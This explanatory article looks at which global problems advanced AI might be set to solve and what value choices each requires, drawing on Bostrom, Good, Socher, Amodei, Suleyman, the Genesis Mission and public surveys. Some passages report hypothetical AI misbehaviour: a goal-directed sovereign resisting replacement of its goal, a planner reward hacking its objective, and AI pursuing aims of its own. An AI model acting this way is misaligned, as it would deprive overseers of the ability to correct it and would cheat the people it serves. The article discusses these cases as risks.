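# Which global problems advanced AI should be asked to solve, and what value assumptions this requires

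## What does it mean to give a global problem to an AI?

Giving a global problem to an artificial intelligence (AI) means assigning a computer system part of the work of ending a harm that many countries share. That part may be as small as suggesting a compound for chemists to test, or it may include nearly everything, such as deciding which remedy to use, how to make it and who receives it first. Scientists have written about the idea since the early 1960s, and at least one leading AI company took it as its founding purpose. Much of the discussion concerns systems more capable than any that exist today, but a good deal of it would be just as hard if those systems already existed, because it depends on what people want from a solution and who is entitled to choose one for everybody.

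### Basic terms

A *superintelligence* is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in practically every intellectual field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, used nearly this definition and named scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among the fields. Breadth is the demanding part. A pocket calculator beats any accountant at long division and can do nothing else, so it does not qualify, and Bostrom excluded the chess computer Deep Blue largely for the same reason. He also excluded the scientific community, which can do things no single researcher can but does not hang together well enough to count as one intellect. (You cannot, he pointed out, have a conversation with it.)

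A *global problem* is a harm or unmet need that affects people in most countries and that no country can eliminate for everyone by acting alone. For example, a country could vaccinate every resident against seasonal influenza in October, and travelers could still bring the virus back in January.

An *objective* is the quantity or instruction that people set an AI system to pursue, and a *success criterion* is the test they use to decide whether the problem is solved. The two can easily differ. For example, a car's navigation system has the objective of minimising travel time, but the driver may judge the trip by whether a winding mountain road made the children carsick.

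*Value aggregation* means combining many people's differing values or preferences into one ranking or decision. For example, five people share an office with one thermostat. Three want 18 degrees, one wants 22 and one wants 24. A majority vote would set the thermostat at 18, and averaging their preferences would set it at 20. A rule that keeps the unhappiest person as close as possible to their preferred temperature would set it at 21, which is at most three degrees from what anyone wants. Each rule is fair in some sense, but they give different temperatures and the office can choose only one.

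### Oracle, genie and sovereign

How much of a problem people hand over to an AI depends on the kind of system it is. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter of Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence*, summarises several kinds that the book distinguishes. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for another. A sovereign acts on its own in the world to pursue objectives that may reach far into the future. Suppose that a group of health ministries wants to end malaria, which mosquitoes spread in much of the tropics and travellers carry to many other countries.

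When the ministries ask an oracle how they could end malaria, they get a written answer. It might contain a vaccine design, a schedule for spraying and bed nets, and an assessment of a gene drive, which is a genetic change that spreads through wild mosquitoes because nearly all of a carrier's offspring inherit it. The answer has no effect on malaria until people act on it. People still choose the question, check the answer, find the money and decide whether to release anything. Some answers are much easier to check than others. A laboratory can test whether a compound kills the parasite, so a good compound is useful even if nobody trusts the system that proposed it. But the only full test of an assurance that the gene drive will leave other species unharmed is to release it.

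Even an oracle needs goals, so using one does not spare people from choosing them. *Superintelligence 15* quotes an old argument by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that a system needs goals to work out what to learn and which of all possible responses to return. In the malaria case, the cheapest plan, the fastest plan and the plan with the fewest deaths along the way are probably different, and an oracle that returns one of them has ranked them somehow.

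"End malaria" is a poor order for a genie, an AI that carries out one command and then waits for the next. An entry on LessWrong, a discussion forum about AI and rationality, describes a genie's orders as limited in scope, so that the system can complete them with bounded effort and resources. Guaranteeing that nobody will ever catch malaria again would take unlimited effort, because one more monitoring station always makes a new outbreak slightly less likely. The ministries would have to divide the request into smaller orders, such as bringing cases in one province below one per thousand people by December, using only the drugs in certain warehouses. The genie would choose the routes, the timing and the order in which to visit villages, and people would then decide whether to give another command and what it should be.

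Bostrom would like a genie to follow the intention behind a command rather than its exact words, and he suggests that it could describe its plan before acting. *Superintelligence 15* questions how much such a preview would help. The consequences for a whole province will not fit into a briefing, so the genie has to summarise, and it can flag only features it already suspects people might dislike. If it is wrong about what they value and doesn't know it, the preview will look fine. Supervision also takes time. A daily check-in would hardly slow a fast system, but requiring an official to understand every decision about every truck would slow it badly, and closely supervised systems might then lose out to unsupervised rivals.

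The ministries give a sovereign a standing goal, such as keeping the world free of malaria, and the system works on it indefinitely. It decides whether to begin with vaccines or mosquitoes, changes course when the parasite becomes resistant to a drug, places orders with factories and perhaps bargains with governments. People make almost all of their decisions at the start, when they word the goal and its limits. Correcting the system later may be difficult because, as Bostrom argued in 2003, a system with a clear top goal judges every option by whether it serves that goal, and letting somebody replace the goal would usually serve it badly. He offered this as reassurance that a friendly system would stay friendly, but it is equally a reason to worry about a goal that is slightly wrong.

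The definition of "sovereign" is broader than the word suggests. According to *Superintelligence 15*, an AI that did an office job without taking over anything would count as one. One reader of the guide suggested that self-driving cars and automated trading systems are present-day sovereigns, industrial robots are genies, and search engines are oracles.

For the malaria request, the decisions fall roughly like this:

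| Decision | Oracle | Genie | Sovereign |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to ask for | People, question by question | People, command by command | People, once, at the start |
| Which method to use | People, with the answer in hand | The system, within the command's limits | The system |
| Carrying it out | People | The system | The system |
| Whether to continue | People | People, after each command | The system, unless its designers kept a way to stop it |
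| Whether malaria has ended | People | People | The system, by the criterion it received |

The columns overlap more than they appear to. Bostrom thinks that each kind of system could more or less imitate the others. If ministries asked an oracle for step-by-step instructions and followed them without thinking, it would function much like a genie, with the ministries carrying out its plans. The left-hand column is also not necessarily the safest. "People" there may mean a single operator, and an oracle that works exactly as intended gives a great deal of power to whoever asks the questions.

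### How the idea developed

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, the statistician I. J. Good (1962) extrapolated from the computers of his day, which could play draughts and prove elementary theorems, to a machine that could take on the hardest problems of science. He suggested that if people could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could probably, at many times the expense, build one with that of a baby, and then of a baby Newton. They would educate it, teach it how it worked and ask it to design a larger machine. Medicine would then make "giant strides every month". He guessed that this would happen in 1978. Good also expected the machines to give political and economic advice, which he thought would be needed to make up for the overpopulation they would cause by ending disease and the unemployment they would cause by making robots cheap.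 He wanted there eventually to be only one such "oracle", under the control of the United Nations.

One of the book's associate editors added a note in square brackets at the end. Some scientific problems, it ran, might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a very long time to make headway, and human scientists might have an advantage where the clues come from experiences that nobody can put into machine language. (The editor's example was psychical research, which has aged less well than the argument.)

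Three years later, Good (1965) took a more urgent tone in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which opens with the claim that the survival of man depends on building such a machine early. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far outdo even the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work. Since designing machines is intellectual work, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, those could design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

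Bostrom took up the last-invention claim in 2003 and spent much of his essay on something close to Good's proviso. He found it hard to think of any problem that a superintelligence could not solve or at least help to solve, and he named disease, poverty and environmental destruction. He was assuming that the superintelligence would have advanced nanotechnology, which it would have developed itself. He then asked what could go wrong with the choice of goal. In his famous example, a system with the top goal of making paperclips converts the Earth into factories. A less famous worry is closer to the malaria case. A superintelligence might bring about a state of affairs that people today would call desirable, but they might discover only afterwards that it had irreversibly lost something essential to human flourishing.

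Demis Hassabis told Fortune that when he founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, the plan was to solve intelligence first and then use it to solve everything else. After Google bought the company in 2014, he compared the project to the Apollo programme, IBTimes UK reported. The comparison fits the first goal better than the second. Apollo had one destination, and anyone with a television could see whether the astronauts had reached it, but there is no agreed list of the problems in "everything else" and no clear point at which they would all be solved.

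AI systems of late 2026 can do some research tasks alone, but nobody could give one a problem like malaria and leave it to work unsupervised. For METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated a measure of how long a task models can complete. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, repeats a press figure of about one human working week. The models' judgement is weaker. METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). OpenAI estimates that its agents finished 35 per cent of research tasks of four to eight hours without human help in October, up from 13 per cent in March (TechRadar, *OpenAI claims AI agents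 now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*). Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes such workplace figures as evidence that benchmarks overstate what the systems can do in messier settings.

### What "solved" means, and who decides

Richard Socher, chief executive of the AI company you.com, wrote *Before superintelligent AI can solve major challenges* for the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in January 2026. He argued that people must first agree on what it means to solve a problem, and he asked who gets to define it. One of his examples is the instruction to grow the economy and solve economic inequality. This could mean making incomes equal or making opportunities equal. It could also mean leaving some inequality as a reward for innovation, or accepting slower growth to reduce inequality. A capable system would act differently under each of these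 readings.

Socher had met this difficulty in the AI Economist, a project in which he and his colleagues built a simulated economy with AI agents as workers and an AI planner that learned to set their taxes. The planner's objective was equality multiplied by productivity. To use invented numbers, a tax system with an equality score of 0.8 and an output of 100 would score 80, the same as one with an equality score of 0.5 and an output of 160, though plenty of voters would prefer one to the other. The formula also gives no weight to anything it omits. As Socher observes, the planner could have met its objective while destroying the environment or leaving everyone equally miserable. This would be reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way that nobody wanted.

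Socher's question contains four separate questions, and people can agree on one while disagreeing on the rest. *Feasibility* concerns whether more intelligence would end malaria, or whether something else limits progress, such as the years that a vaccine trial takes. The associate editor who annotated Good's essay raised this worry in 1962. *Priority* concerns whether malaria should come before other uses of the same machines and money, such as work on tuberculosis. *Specification* covers the objective and the success criterion. No deaths, no cases and no parasite left anywhere are different goals, and if a plan eradicated the parasite by wiping out several species of mosquito, some people would see a triumph and others a new harm. *Authority* concerns who may settle these matters. Mosquitoes cross borders, so a ministry that releases a gene drive also decides for neighbouring countries.

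Socher is most useful on specification. He proposes a new profession, "reward engineering", whose members would turn social goals into precise instructions and look for ways a system could follow them literally and produce something useless. This seems a sensible job to create, but explaining to ministries that "no cases" and "no deaths" lead to different programmes doesn't give a reward engineer the right to choose between them. On who should have that authority, Socher mostly lists what others might say (global consensus, competition, democratic processes, experts, markets) and adds that regulation should come industry by industry, where AI touches people's lives.

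*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) notes that states, firms and individuals hold different values, and does not argue for one set. Instead, it examines how the weight someone now gives to a value, such as economic equality, should change in the special circumstances that superintelligence would bring. If the changes are similar for people of many outlooks, they can agree on which way policy should move. But they would still start with different weights, and a system that needs a single objective would still lack one.

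People could also put Socher's question to the AI itself. Bostrom suggested in 2003 that people who are unsure how to evaluate outcomes could ask a superintelligence to estimate how they would judge those outcomes if they had better memories, more intelligence and a very long time to think carefully. He argued that a superintelligence would do ethics better than human thinkers, to the extent that ethics is a matter of reasoning and evidence. This approach might well protect the ministries from the effects of a badly worded request. They would still have to decide whose judgment the system should estimate, and Bostrom warned that developers might build it to serve only themselves or whoever commissioned it.

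## Which problems have been proposed, and by whom?

Since 2024 the heads of several AI companies have named specific problems within the "everything else" that Hassabis hoped to solve. The United States government has also published a list, and the United Nations has had one since 2015. In late 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also asked more than 130,000 people what they wanted from AI. Disease and energy appear in almost all of these sources. The lists differ greatly in how exact their targets are and who would benefit, and these differences tend to reflect the proposer's business or politics.

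### Amodei's five areas

The most detailed list from an AI company is in *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He names five areas: biology and physical health, neuroscience and mental health, economic development and poverty, peace and governance, and work and meaning. His guesses cover the five to ten years after "powerful AI" arrives. He defines this as a system that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, works alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies. This definition is close to Bostrom's definition of superintelligence.

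The health targets are the boldest. Amodei thinks AI could deliver 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten, even though intelligence cannot speed up some processes, such as cell growth. He expects reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease, prevention of Alzheimer's, and a fall of at least 95 per cent in both cancer deaths and new cases. He also expects the human lifespan to double to about 150, though he concedes in a footnote that it might not be possible to confirm this within the decade.

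He also expects cures for most mental illness, and changes that go beyond treating illness. People would control their own weight, appearance and reproduction, and would spend more of their lives in moments of inspiration, compassion and joy. These prospects are attractive, but they differ from curing a disease because it is hard to say when the work would be finished. Doctors can tell when a patient no longer has tuberculosis, but a healthy person who wants more of these moments has nothing to be cured of.

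Amodei is less confident about poverty, because economies depend on what people and governments choose to do. He puts yearly output per person at about $2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States. He guesses that "maybe 50%" of AI-driven health benefits could reach even the poorest countries in five to ten years. He suggests aiming for the developing world to be substantially healthier by then than rich countries are today.

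His "dream scenario" for the developing world is economic growth of 20 per cent a year, half from better economic decisions made with AI's help and half from the spread of new technology. Several East Asian economies sustained about 10 per cent in the late twentieth century. He says that 20 per cent would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current output per person in five to ten years, but that none of this would happen by default. Five years looks too short. With no population growth, output per person of $2,000 would rise to about $5,000 after five years and $12,400, which is near China's level, after ten. Africa's population is growing, so even ten years is optimistic.

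Under the same heading, Amodei hopes for a second Green Revolution in farming and for technology that makes it much cheaper to limit climate change, but he gives no figures for either. His goals for the last two areas are vaguer than those for biology and include no numerical targets. He sees no strong reason to think AI will advance peace or democracy by default, and proposes that a coalition of democracies take the lead. On work and meaning, he apologises for the short discussion and says he has no clear answers.

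In January 2026 Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Axios called a sequel in *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The essay restates the five areas in a sentence, then turns to five risks that people must get through first. AI systems might pursue aims of their own, terrorists might use them for mass destruction, and a dictator or company might use them to seize power. AI might also put people out of work and concentrate wealth, or change the world faster than people can cope with.

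In 2026, Amodei discusses some of his 2024 hopes among the risks. He still hopes for longer lives and new control over human biology, but warns that such rapid changes could go very wrong, for instance if efforts to make people smarter also made them less stable. He recalls having suggested that sustained economic growth of 10 to 20 per cent a year might be possible, but no longer presents this as a dream for poor countries in particular. He now discusses it alongside his prediction that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and the prospect of personal fortunes in the trillions of dollars.

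In the first essay he considers inequality between countries the most important kind and is fairly hopeful about inequality within rich countries. In the second he calls for progressive taxation and reports that Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth.

Amodei's company, Anthropic, sells the technology that would do all this, which is a fair reason to discount his forecasts somewhat. He acknowledged the problem in 2024, when he explained that he had said little about AI's benefits partly because companies that talk about them can come off like propagandists. But some of what he asks for in 2026, including a possible tax aimed at AI firms, would cost Anthropic money.

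### Root problems, medicine and a companion

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote a much shorter list. In *The Intelligence Age* (2024) he predicted that triumphs such as fixing the climate, establishing a space colony and discovering all of physics would eventually become commonplace. Of these, only fixing the climate would end a harm that countries share, though many people would like to know the laws of physics even if the knowledge had no use. Altman also argued there that the world must produce far more energy and chips for AI. OpenAI needs both in enormous quantities, and Altman has invested heavily in the fusion company Helion.

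Hassabis offers a way of choosing problems more than a list. He pictures knowledge as a tree and looks for "root node problems", whose solutions open many branches of research. His usual example is protein folding. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids, and biologists use the predictions in research on drugs, enzymes and much else. The predictions were easy to test because laboratories had already measured some of the shapes. But solving the problem did not settle which research people would pursue next, or for whose benefit. Hassabis founded the drug-discovery company Isomorphic Labs, which has a commercial reason to pursue research that leads to medicines people can pay for.

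Mustafa Suleyman co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis and now heads Microsoft AI. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) starts by asking what kind of AI the world wants. He proposes "humanist superintelligence", meaning very capable systems that people build for particular problems, mostly one domain at a time, with limits on how far the systems may act alone. He would put avoiding harm before acceleration, and he rejects the aim of building one system that beats people at every task.

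Suleyman chooses tasks for AI partly for safety reasons. He says he has met nobody with a reassuring explanation of how people could guarantee the safety of a system designed to keep getting smarter than they are. He argues that a system for medicine alone poses less severe problems of containment (keeping it secure and under control) and alignment (making it care enough about people not to harm them). Such a system would also be too narrow to count as a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

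He names three domains. The first is a cheap AI companion for everyone who wants one, which would help people learn, get things done and handle the mental load of everyday life. The second is "medical superintelligence", which he expects within a few years and which would make world-class clinical knowledge available everywhere. He cites as evidence Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, which scored 85 per cent on the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s case challenges. He says that doctors score at most about 20 per cent and order many more expensive tests. The cases are a demanding test of diagnosis, but they don't measure whether patients get better. The third domain is energy, where he predicts cheap and abundant renewable generation and storage before 2040.

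These domains are not very narrow. A companion that teaches algebra, manages a calendar and gives frank personal advice needs some competence in most areas of ordinary life. Suleyman describes energy work that covers batteries, fusion, carbon removal, water systems and supply chains. If the safety argument depends on keeping each system within one field, his examples weaken it.

They also suit Microsoft, which already sells an AI assistant and needs a lot of electricity. Suleyman names data centres among the causes of an expected 34 per cent rise in electricity consumption through 2050. Microsoft's interest doesn't make cheap clean energy less valuable to everyone else.

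In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, committed $25 billion to health, including research on cures, and to "AI resilience", which means technical protection against the risks of AI, much as cybersecurity protects internet users. The commitment specifies an amount to spend, which is easier to verify than a promise to cure something, but it sets no target for improving health. The foundation's wealth consists largely of its stake in OpenAI, so it can give more if OpenAI's business prospers, and part of the programme addresses dangers that this business helps create.

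### Two lists from governments

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, an American programme to speed up science with AI, by executive order in November 2025. Its overall aim, according to the Department of Energy, is to double the productivity and impact of American research and development within a decade. The department's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* describes 26 tasks and explains what AI should do in each and how the country would benefit.

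A few of the tasks have numerical targets. The Department of Energy wants to deploy nuclear power at least twice as fast and cut its operating costs by more than half. For the electricity grid, it wants to speed up decisions by 20 to 100 times and improve cost and reliability by at least 10 per cent. Other tasks are open-ended, such as unifying physics "from quarks to the cosmos".

Eight of the 26 concern nuclear weapons and nuclear security. They include designing and producing weapons faster, speeding up the purification of plutonium, and tracing the origin of nuclear material after an attack. None of the 26 is about climate change, and one aims partly to recover more oil and gas. The list reflects the department's work and the administration's goals, which include American "energy dominance" and less reliance on foreign suppliers. Fusion power or better batteries would still be useful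 in Kenya or Peru, but the list includes no plan for getting them there.

The Genesis Mission has grown quickly. In July, the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) reported nearly 300 projects. *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI* (Washenko, 2026) noted that several federal agencies were contributing. By the autumn, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*, the portfolio included health and space, and the department had received more than 5,000 proposals. *Genesis Mission highlights research advancements* reports 33 national challenge projects.

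The vocabulary has also grown to include "Super Intelligence (SI) for science", the stated purpose of the October awards in the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). The phrase there covers research projects already under way, so it does not imply that anyone has built a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

Companies also have an interest in the programme, since a researcher who learns to work with a company's model on donated credit may well become a paying customer. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* puts companies' contributions at $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and similar support, alongside more than $5 billion from around 15 agencies. According to MeriTalk, project teams typically keep ownership of their inventions, while the government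 gets the right to use them. FedScoop reported that both chambers of Congress rejected a White House request for a separate $1.2 billion budget for the department's AI and quantum office, and that the Senate's draft allowed about $468 million for work related to the mission.

The overall aim would be difficult to check. Darío Gil, who directs the mission, said the country spends $1 trillion a year on research and development and that he wants to double what it gets for the money. Yet he and the laboratory directors beside him declined to define success by a single outcome, MeriTalk reported. There are good reasons to fund many projects at once, but somebody would have to decide which results to count, because laboratories could produce twice as many papers without producing twice as many treatments. In *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission*, the Institute for Progress, a Washington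 think tank, asked the department for quantifiable outcomes and urged Congress to require clarity about concrete goals before supporting the programme.

The United Nations list is far broader. In 2015 its member states adopted 17 Sustainable Development Goals and 169 targets, most with a deadline of 2030. The goals include poverty, hunger, health, education, clean energy, inequality, climate and peace. Some targets are quite specific, such as reducing maternal deaths worldwide to fewer than 70 per 100,000 live births and ending the epidemics of AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria.

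The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, has used the Sustainable Development Goals as the frame for its AI for Good programme since 2017, although the goals were not written with AI in mind. They have a better claim to represent the world than any company's list, though it was governments, not the public, that agreed to them. A text that so many governments must accept tends to include almost everything, so it gives little help to someone who can start only three projects.

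In *The role of artificial intelligence in achieving the Sustainable Development Goals* (2020), an early study of AI's effects on the goals, Ricardo Vinuesa and colleagues asked experts to review published evidence on each of the 169 targets. They concluded that AI might help with 134 and hinder 59. These add up to 193, so at least 24 targets must be in both groups. For example, AI could help a country manage its electricity supply, while the computers that run AI use more of that electricity. The count is now mostly of historical interest because it predates today's general-purpose systems and gives a slight effect on one target the same weight as a large effect on another.

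### What members of the public ask for

Anthropic ran two large studies at the end of 2025. For the first, *Results from the first Anthropic Public Record* (Anthropic, 2026), it commissioned the polling company YouGov to survey 51,993 people aged 16 and over in the United States, online, in November and December. Respondents chose their top three hopes for AI from a list of 17. The most common choice was curing diseases such as cancer or Alzheimer's (48 per cent), followed by helping people with disabilities (36 per cent), and then technological progress and making life easier in general (23 per cent each).

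Therapy and reducing loneliness ranked near the bottom. Suleyman's companion would do more than keep people company, and he says it should support human relationships and never replace them. But the result suggests that Americans are not asking for AI to keep them company. Respondents could choose only from items that Anthropic had written, and the winning item probably benefited from naming cancer and Alzheimer's. Still, a lead of 12 percentage points in a sample this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

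The second study, Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, used a version of Claude to interview 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries and 70 languages. The central question was "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?" Claude then sorted each person's answer into one main category. The largest, at 18.8 per cent, was professional excellence, which meant handing over routine work to concentrate on better work. Personal transformation, managing daily life and having more free time came next. Only 9.4 per cent mainly wanted AI to solve large societal problems such as disease, poverty or climate change.

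It would be a mistake to conclude that people care little about global problems. The question ended with "for you", and most people answered it that way. Someone who wished above all for evenings with their children, and would also be delighted by a cure for cancer, would count only under free time. The participants were also people who used Claude and had chosen to do an interview, so they cannot stand for the world's population. Taken together, the two studies suggest that disease comes first when people choose from a list of hopes for AI, but that they mostly think of their own working day when they can ask for anything at all. (Mark Zuckerberg of Meta would rather give each person a powerful system to direct as they like than set common tasks.)

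The people who hoped for social change most often talked about health care, often because a relative had died or a doctor had missed something. Education came second. Participants in low- and middle-income countries mentioned teacher shortages and the price of private tutors. Learning was the main wish of 14 per cent of participants in Central Asia and 13 per cent in South Asia, compared with 8 per cent worldwide. The company leaders hardly mention education in their lists, except as something Suleyman's companion would help with.

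Anthropic stands to gain from finding that people hope for a great deal from AI, but it also reported that only 15 per cent of Americans said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. This was the lowest figure for any institution in the survey.

### Common ground and omissions

| Problem | Proposer | Stated target | Beneficiaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease and ageing | Amodei | 50–100 years of progress in 5–10; lifespan of about 150 | Everyone, with perhaps half the benefits reaching the poorest countries in 5–10 years |
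| Poverty | Amodei | 20% yearly growth, as a "dream scenario" | Developing countries |
| Climate, space and physics | Altman | None with a date | Humanity in general |
| Problems that open many others | Hassabis | Varies with the problem | Researchers first, then users of their discoveries |
| Everyday mental load | Suleyman | A cheap companion for all who want one | Individual users |
| Diagnosis and treatment | Suleyman | Expert-level diagnosis within a few years | Patients everywhere |
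| Clean energy | Suleyman | Cheap, abundant renewables and storage before 2040 | Everyone who uses energy |
| Health and AI resilience | OpenAI Foundation | $25 billion in spending | Patients, and people exposed to AI's risks |
| Nuclear power and the grid | Department of Energy | Nuclear deployment at least twice as fast; 10% better grid cost and reliability | American homes and businesses |
| Nuclear security | Department of Energy | Response to threats in hours instead of days | The United States, and partly its allies |
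| Poverty, hunger, disease and 14 other goals | United Nations | 169 targets, most due by 2030 | People in all countries |

Disease comes closest to being a common choice, because almost everyone wants cancer cured, researchers can test treatments, and companies can sell them. Energy is popular partly because the companies that propose to make it abundant are among its largest users.

Animal suffering is almost absent from these proposals. Amodei mentions factory farming only because it emits a lot of carbon and laboratory-grown meat would emit less. The Sustainable Development Goals call for protecting species and ecosystems, which countries could do while still keeping billions of chickens in cages.

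The distribution of power gets more attention, but usually as a danger to guard against rather than as a problem for AI to work on. Amodei writes at length about people using wealth to gain political control and says that governments should watch AI companies carefully. The Department of Energy, by contrast, wants the United States to become more powerful.

Future generations would benefit from a cure for malaria or a stable climate, but few of the proposed targets are specifically for them. The clearest exception may be the Genesis Mission's plan to speed up the treatment of some 90 million gallons of radioactive waste, though the Department of Energy justifies it mainly by present costs and renewed use of the sites. Companies answer to customers and investors, and governments answer to voters, but animals and future generations belong to none of these groups and can't be polled about their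 hopes.

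## Which of these problems would more intelligence solve?

Cancer, climate change and hunger appear together on several of the lists, but the obstacles to solving them differ. Nobody knows how to cure most cancers once they have spread, whereas engineers already know how to generate electricity without carbon dioxide, and farmers already grow enough food for everyone. An AI that is very good at making discoveries would clearly be useful against cancer, but it is less obvious how it would help with climate change or hunger.

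### Returns to intelligence

In economics, the marginal return is the extra output from one more unit of something, such as labour, when everything else stays the same. Amodei gives the example of an air force that has run out of planes, which gains little by hiring more pilots. He thinks people should likewise ask how much being smarter would help with a given task, and how soon. He lists five things that could run short once intelligence is plentiful.

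One limit is the speed of the outside world. Cells take time to grow, and scientists often have to finish one experiment before they can design the next. Another is a lack of data. Particle physicists have many theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and a cleverer physicist would have much the same problem. Human constraints include laws, habits and the need for consent. Amodei thinks regulation or misplaced fear has held back nuclear power, supersonic flight and even lifts. Physical law is the most rigid of the five limits, since no intelligence could send a signal faster than light.

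The remaining limit is intrinsic complexity. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. Suppose errors in a weather forecast double every two days. If meteorologists measured today's weather 1,000 times more accurately, the error would need about ten extra doublings to reach its old size, so they could forecast about 20 days further ahead. To gain another 20 days, they would need another thousandfold improvement.

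To apply this list to a problem, one can write down the steps left to solve it, estimate how long each takes, and note what holds it up. The test is whether a much smarter person in charge of a step would finish it sooner. For example, a grower who wants a better apple crosses two trees, plants the seeds, waits five years or more for fruit, and tastes it. A genius would choose better parents, which would avoid some failed attempts, and might read the seedlings' DNA and throw out the bad ones in the first month. But the good ones would still take years to bear fruit.

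Amodei believes more intelligence would help biology a lot, because a few inventions drive most of its progress and most of those could have been made earlier if somebody had thought of them. His best example is CRISPR, a technique for editing genes. Biologists had known about the bacterial immune system behind it since the 1980s, but took some 25 years to realise that they could use it as an editing tool. He also notes that the same few researchers often make several such discoveries, which suggests skill more than luck. This evidence is reasonable but weaker than it looks, because a missed connection is much easier to spot afterwards, and researchers with one famous discovery get more money and better students for the next.

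### How much a bottleneck matters

A *bottleneck* is a factor other than intelligence that limits how fast people can solve a problem. Computer engineers have a formula for its effect, known as Amdahl's law, which they use to work out how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time that people can speed up, and s is how many times faster that share becomes. A drug might take ten years to develop, with 40 per cent of that time spent on laboratory work and 60 per cent on trials in patients. If AI makes the laboratory work 100 times faster and leaves the trials alone, the speed-up is 1 / (0.6 + 0.004), or about 1.66. The laboratory work shrinks from four years to about two weeks, but the drug still takes about six years. Making the laboratory work a million times faster would raise the speed-up only to about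 1.67.

The picture changes considerably if the trials get shorter too:

| Laboratory work | Trials | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 6 years | 10 years | 1 |
| 100 times faster | 6 years | 6.04 years | 1.66 |
| 4 years | 3 years | 7 years | 1.43 |
| 100 times faster | 3 years | 3.04 years | 3.29 |
| 100 times faster | 1 year | 1.04 years | 9.6 |

Halving the length of the trials saves three years with or without AI. Without AI, this makes the whole project 1.43 times faster, but once the laboratory work takes only two weeks, it makes the project almost twice as fast. So the better AI becomes at research, the more a project gains from reforming the stages that follow.

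Amodei argues that better drugs would shorten trials, because much of the delay comes from measuring drugs that barely work. A trial of a drug that works twice as well does need only about a quarter as many patients, since the number required falls roughly with the square of the effect. He cites Covid vaccines as an example of how fast approval can be when something works very well, and thinks even they should have taken only about two months. That seems optimistic, because the first vaccines required two doses three or four weeks apart, and researchers then had to wait for enough volunteers to catch the virus in ordinary life.

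The formula describes one project from start to finish, so it leaves out how many projects can run at once and how often they fail. If AI produced 50 good drug candidates where there used to be one, hospitals could test many of them at the same time, if they could find enough patients. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market, so a system that picked better candidates would make whole trials unnecessary. Amodei can therefore expect biology to progress ten times faster than usual without expecting any single experiment to run ten times faster. He is even open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, but he is very sceptical of 100 years in one, because some experiments have to follow others.

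### Discovery

In a *discovery problem*, nobody yet knows what would work. One example is idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that progressively scars the lungs. Existing drugs slow it but do not stop it. The biotechnology company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a protein to target, TNIK, and to design a molecule that blocks it, now named rentosertib. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that going from finding the target to choosing a drug candidate took roughly 18 months. Insilico's *AI Meets IPF* puts the industry average for choosing a candidate at two and a half to four years. Both figures come from the company, and *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development*, a review of the field, advises caution about the 18 months.

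*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 71 patients took one of three doses of the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. The trial mainly tested safety. Between 72 and 83 per cent of patients on the drug had at least one adverse event, depending on the dose, compared with 71 per cent on placebo. Liver problems and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment. The amount of air patients could force out after a deep breath rose by an average of 98 millilitres among the 18 patients on the highest dose and fell by an average of 20 millilitres among the 17 on placebo.

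That is encouraging, but the groups were tiny. The 95 per cent confidence intervals ran from 11 to 186 millilitres for the highest dose and from −116 to 76 for placebo. A rough calculation from these intervals gives a difference between the groups of about 119 millilitres, with a margin of error of about 125 either way, so chance could just about explain it. The 98 millilitres is a gain over the patients' own starting point, not over placebo as the review describes it. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reported that the investigators want longer trials in larger and more varied groups.

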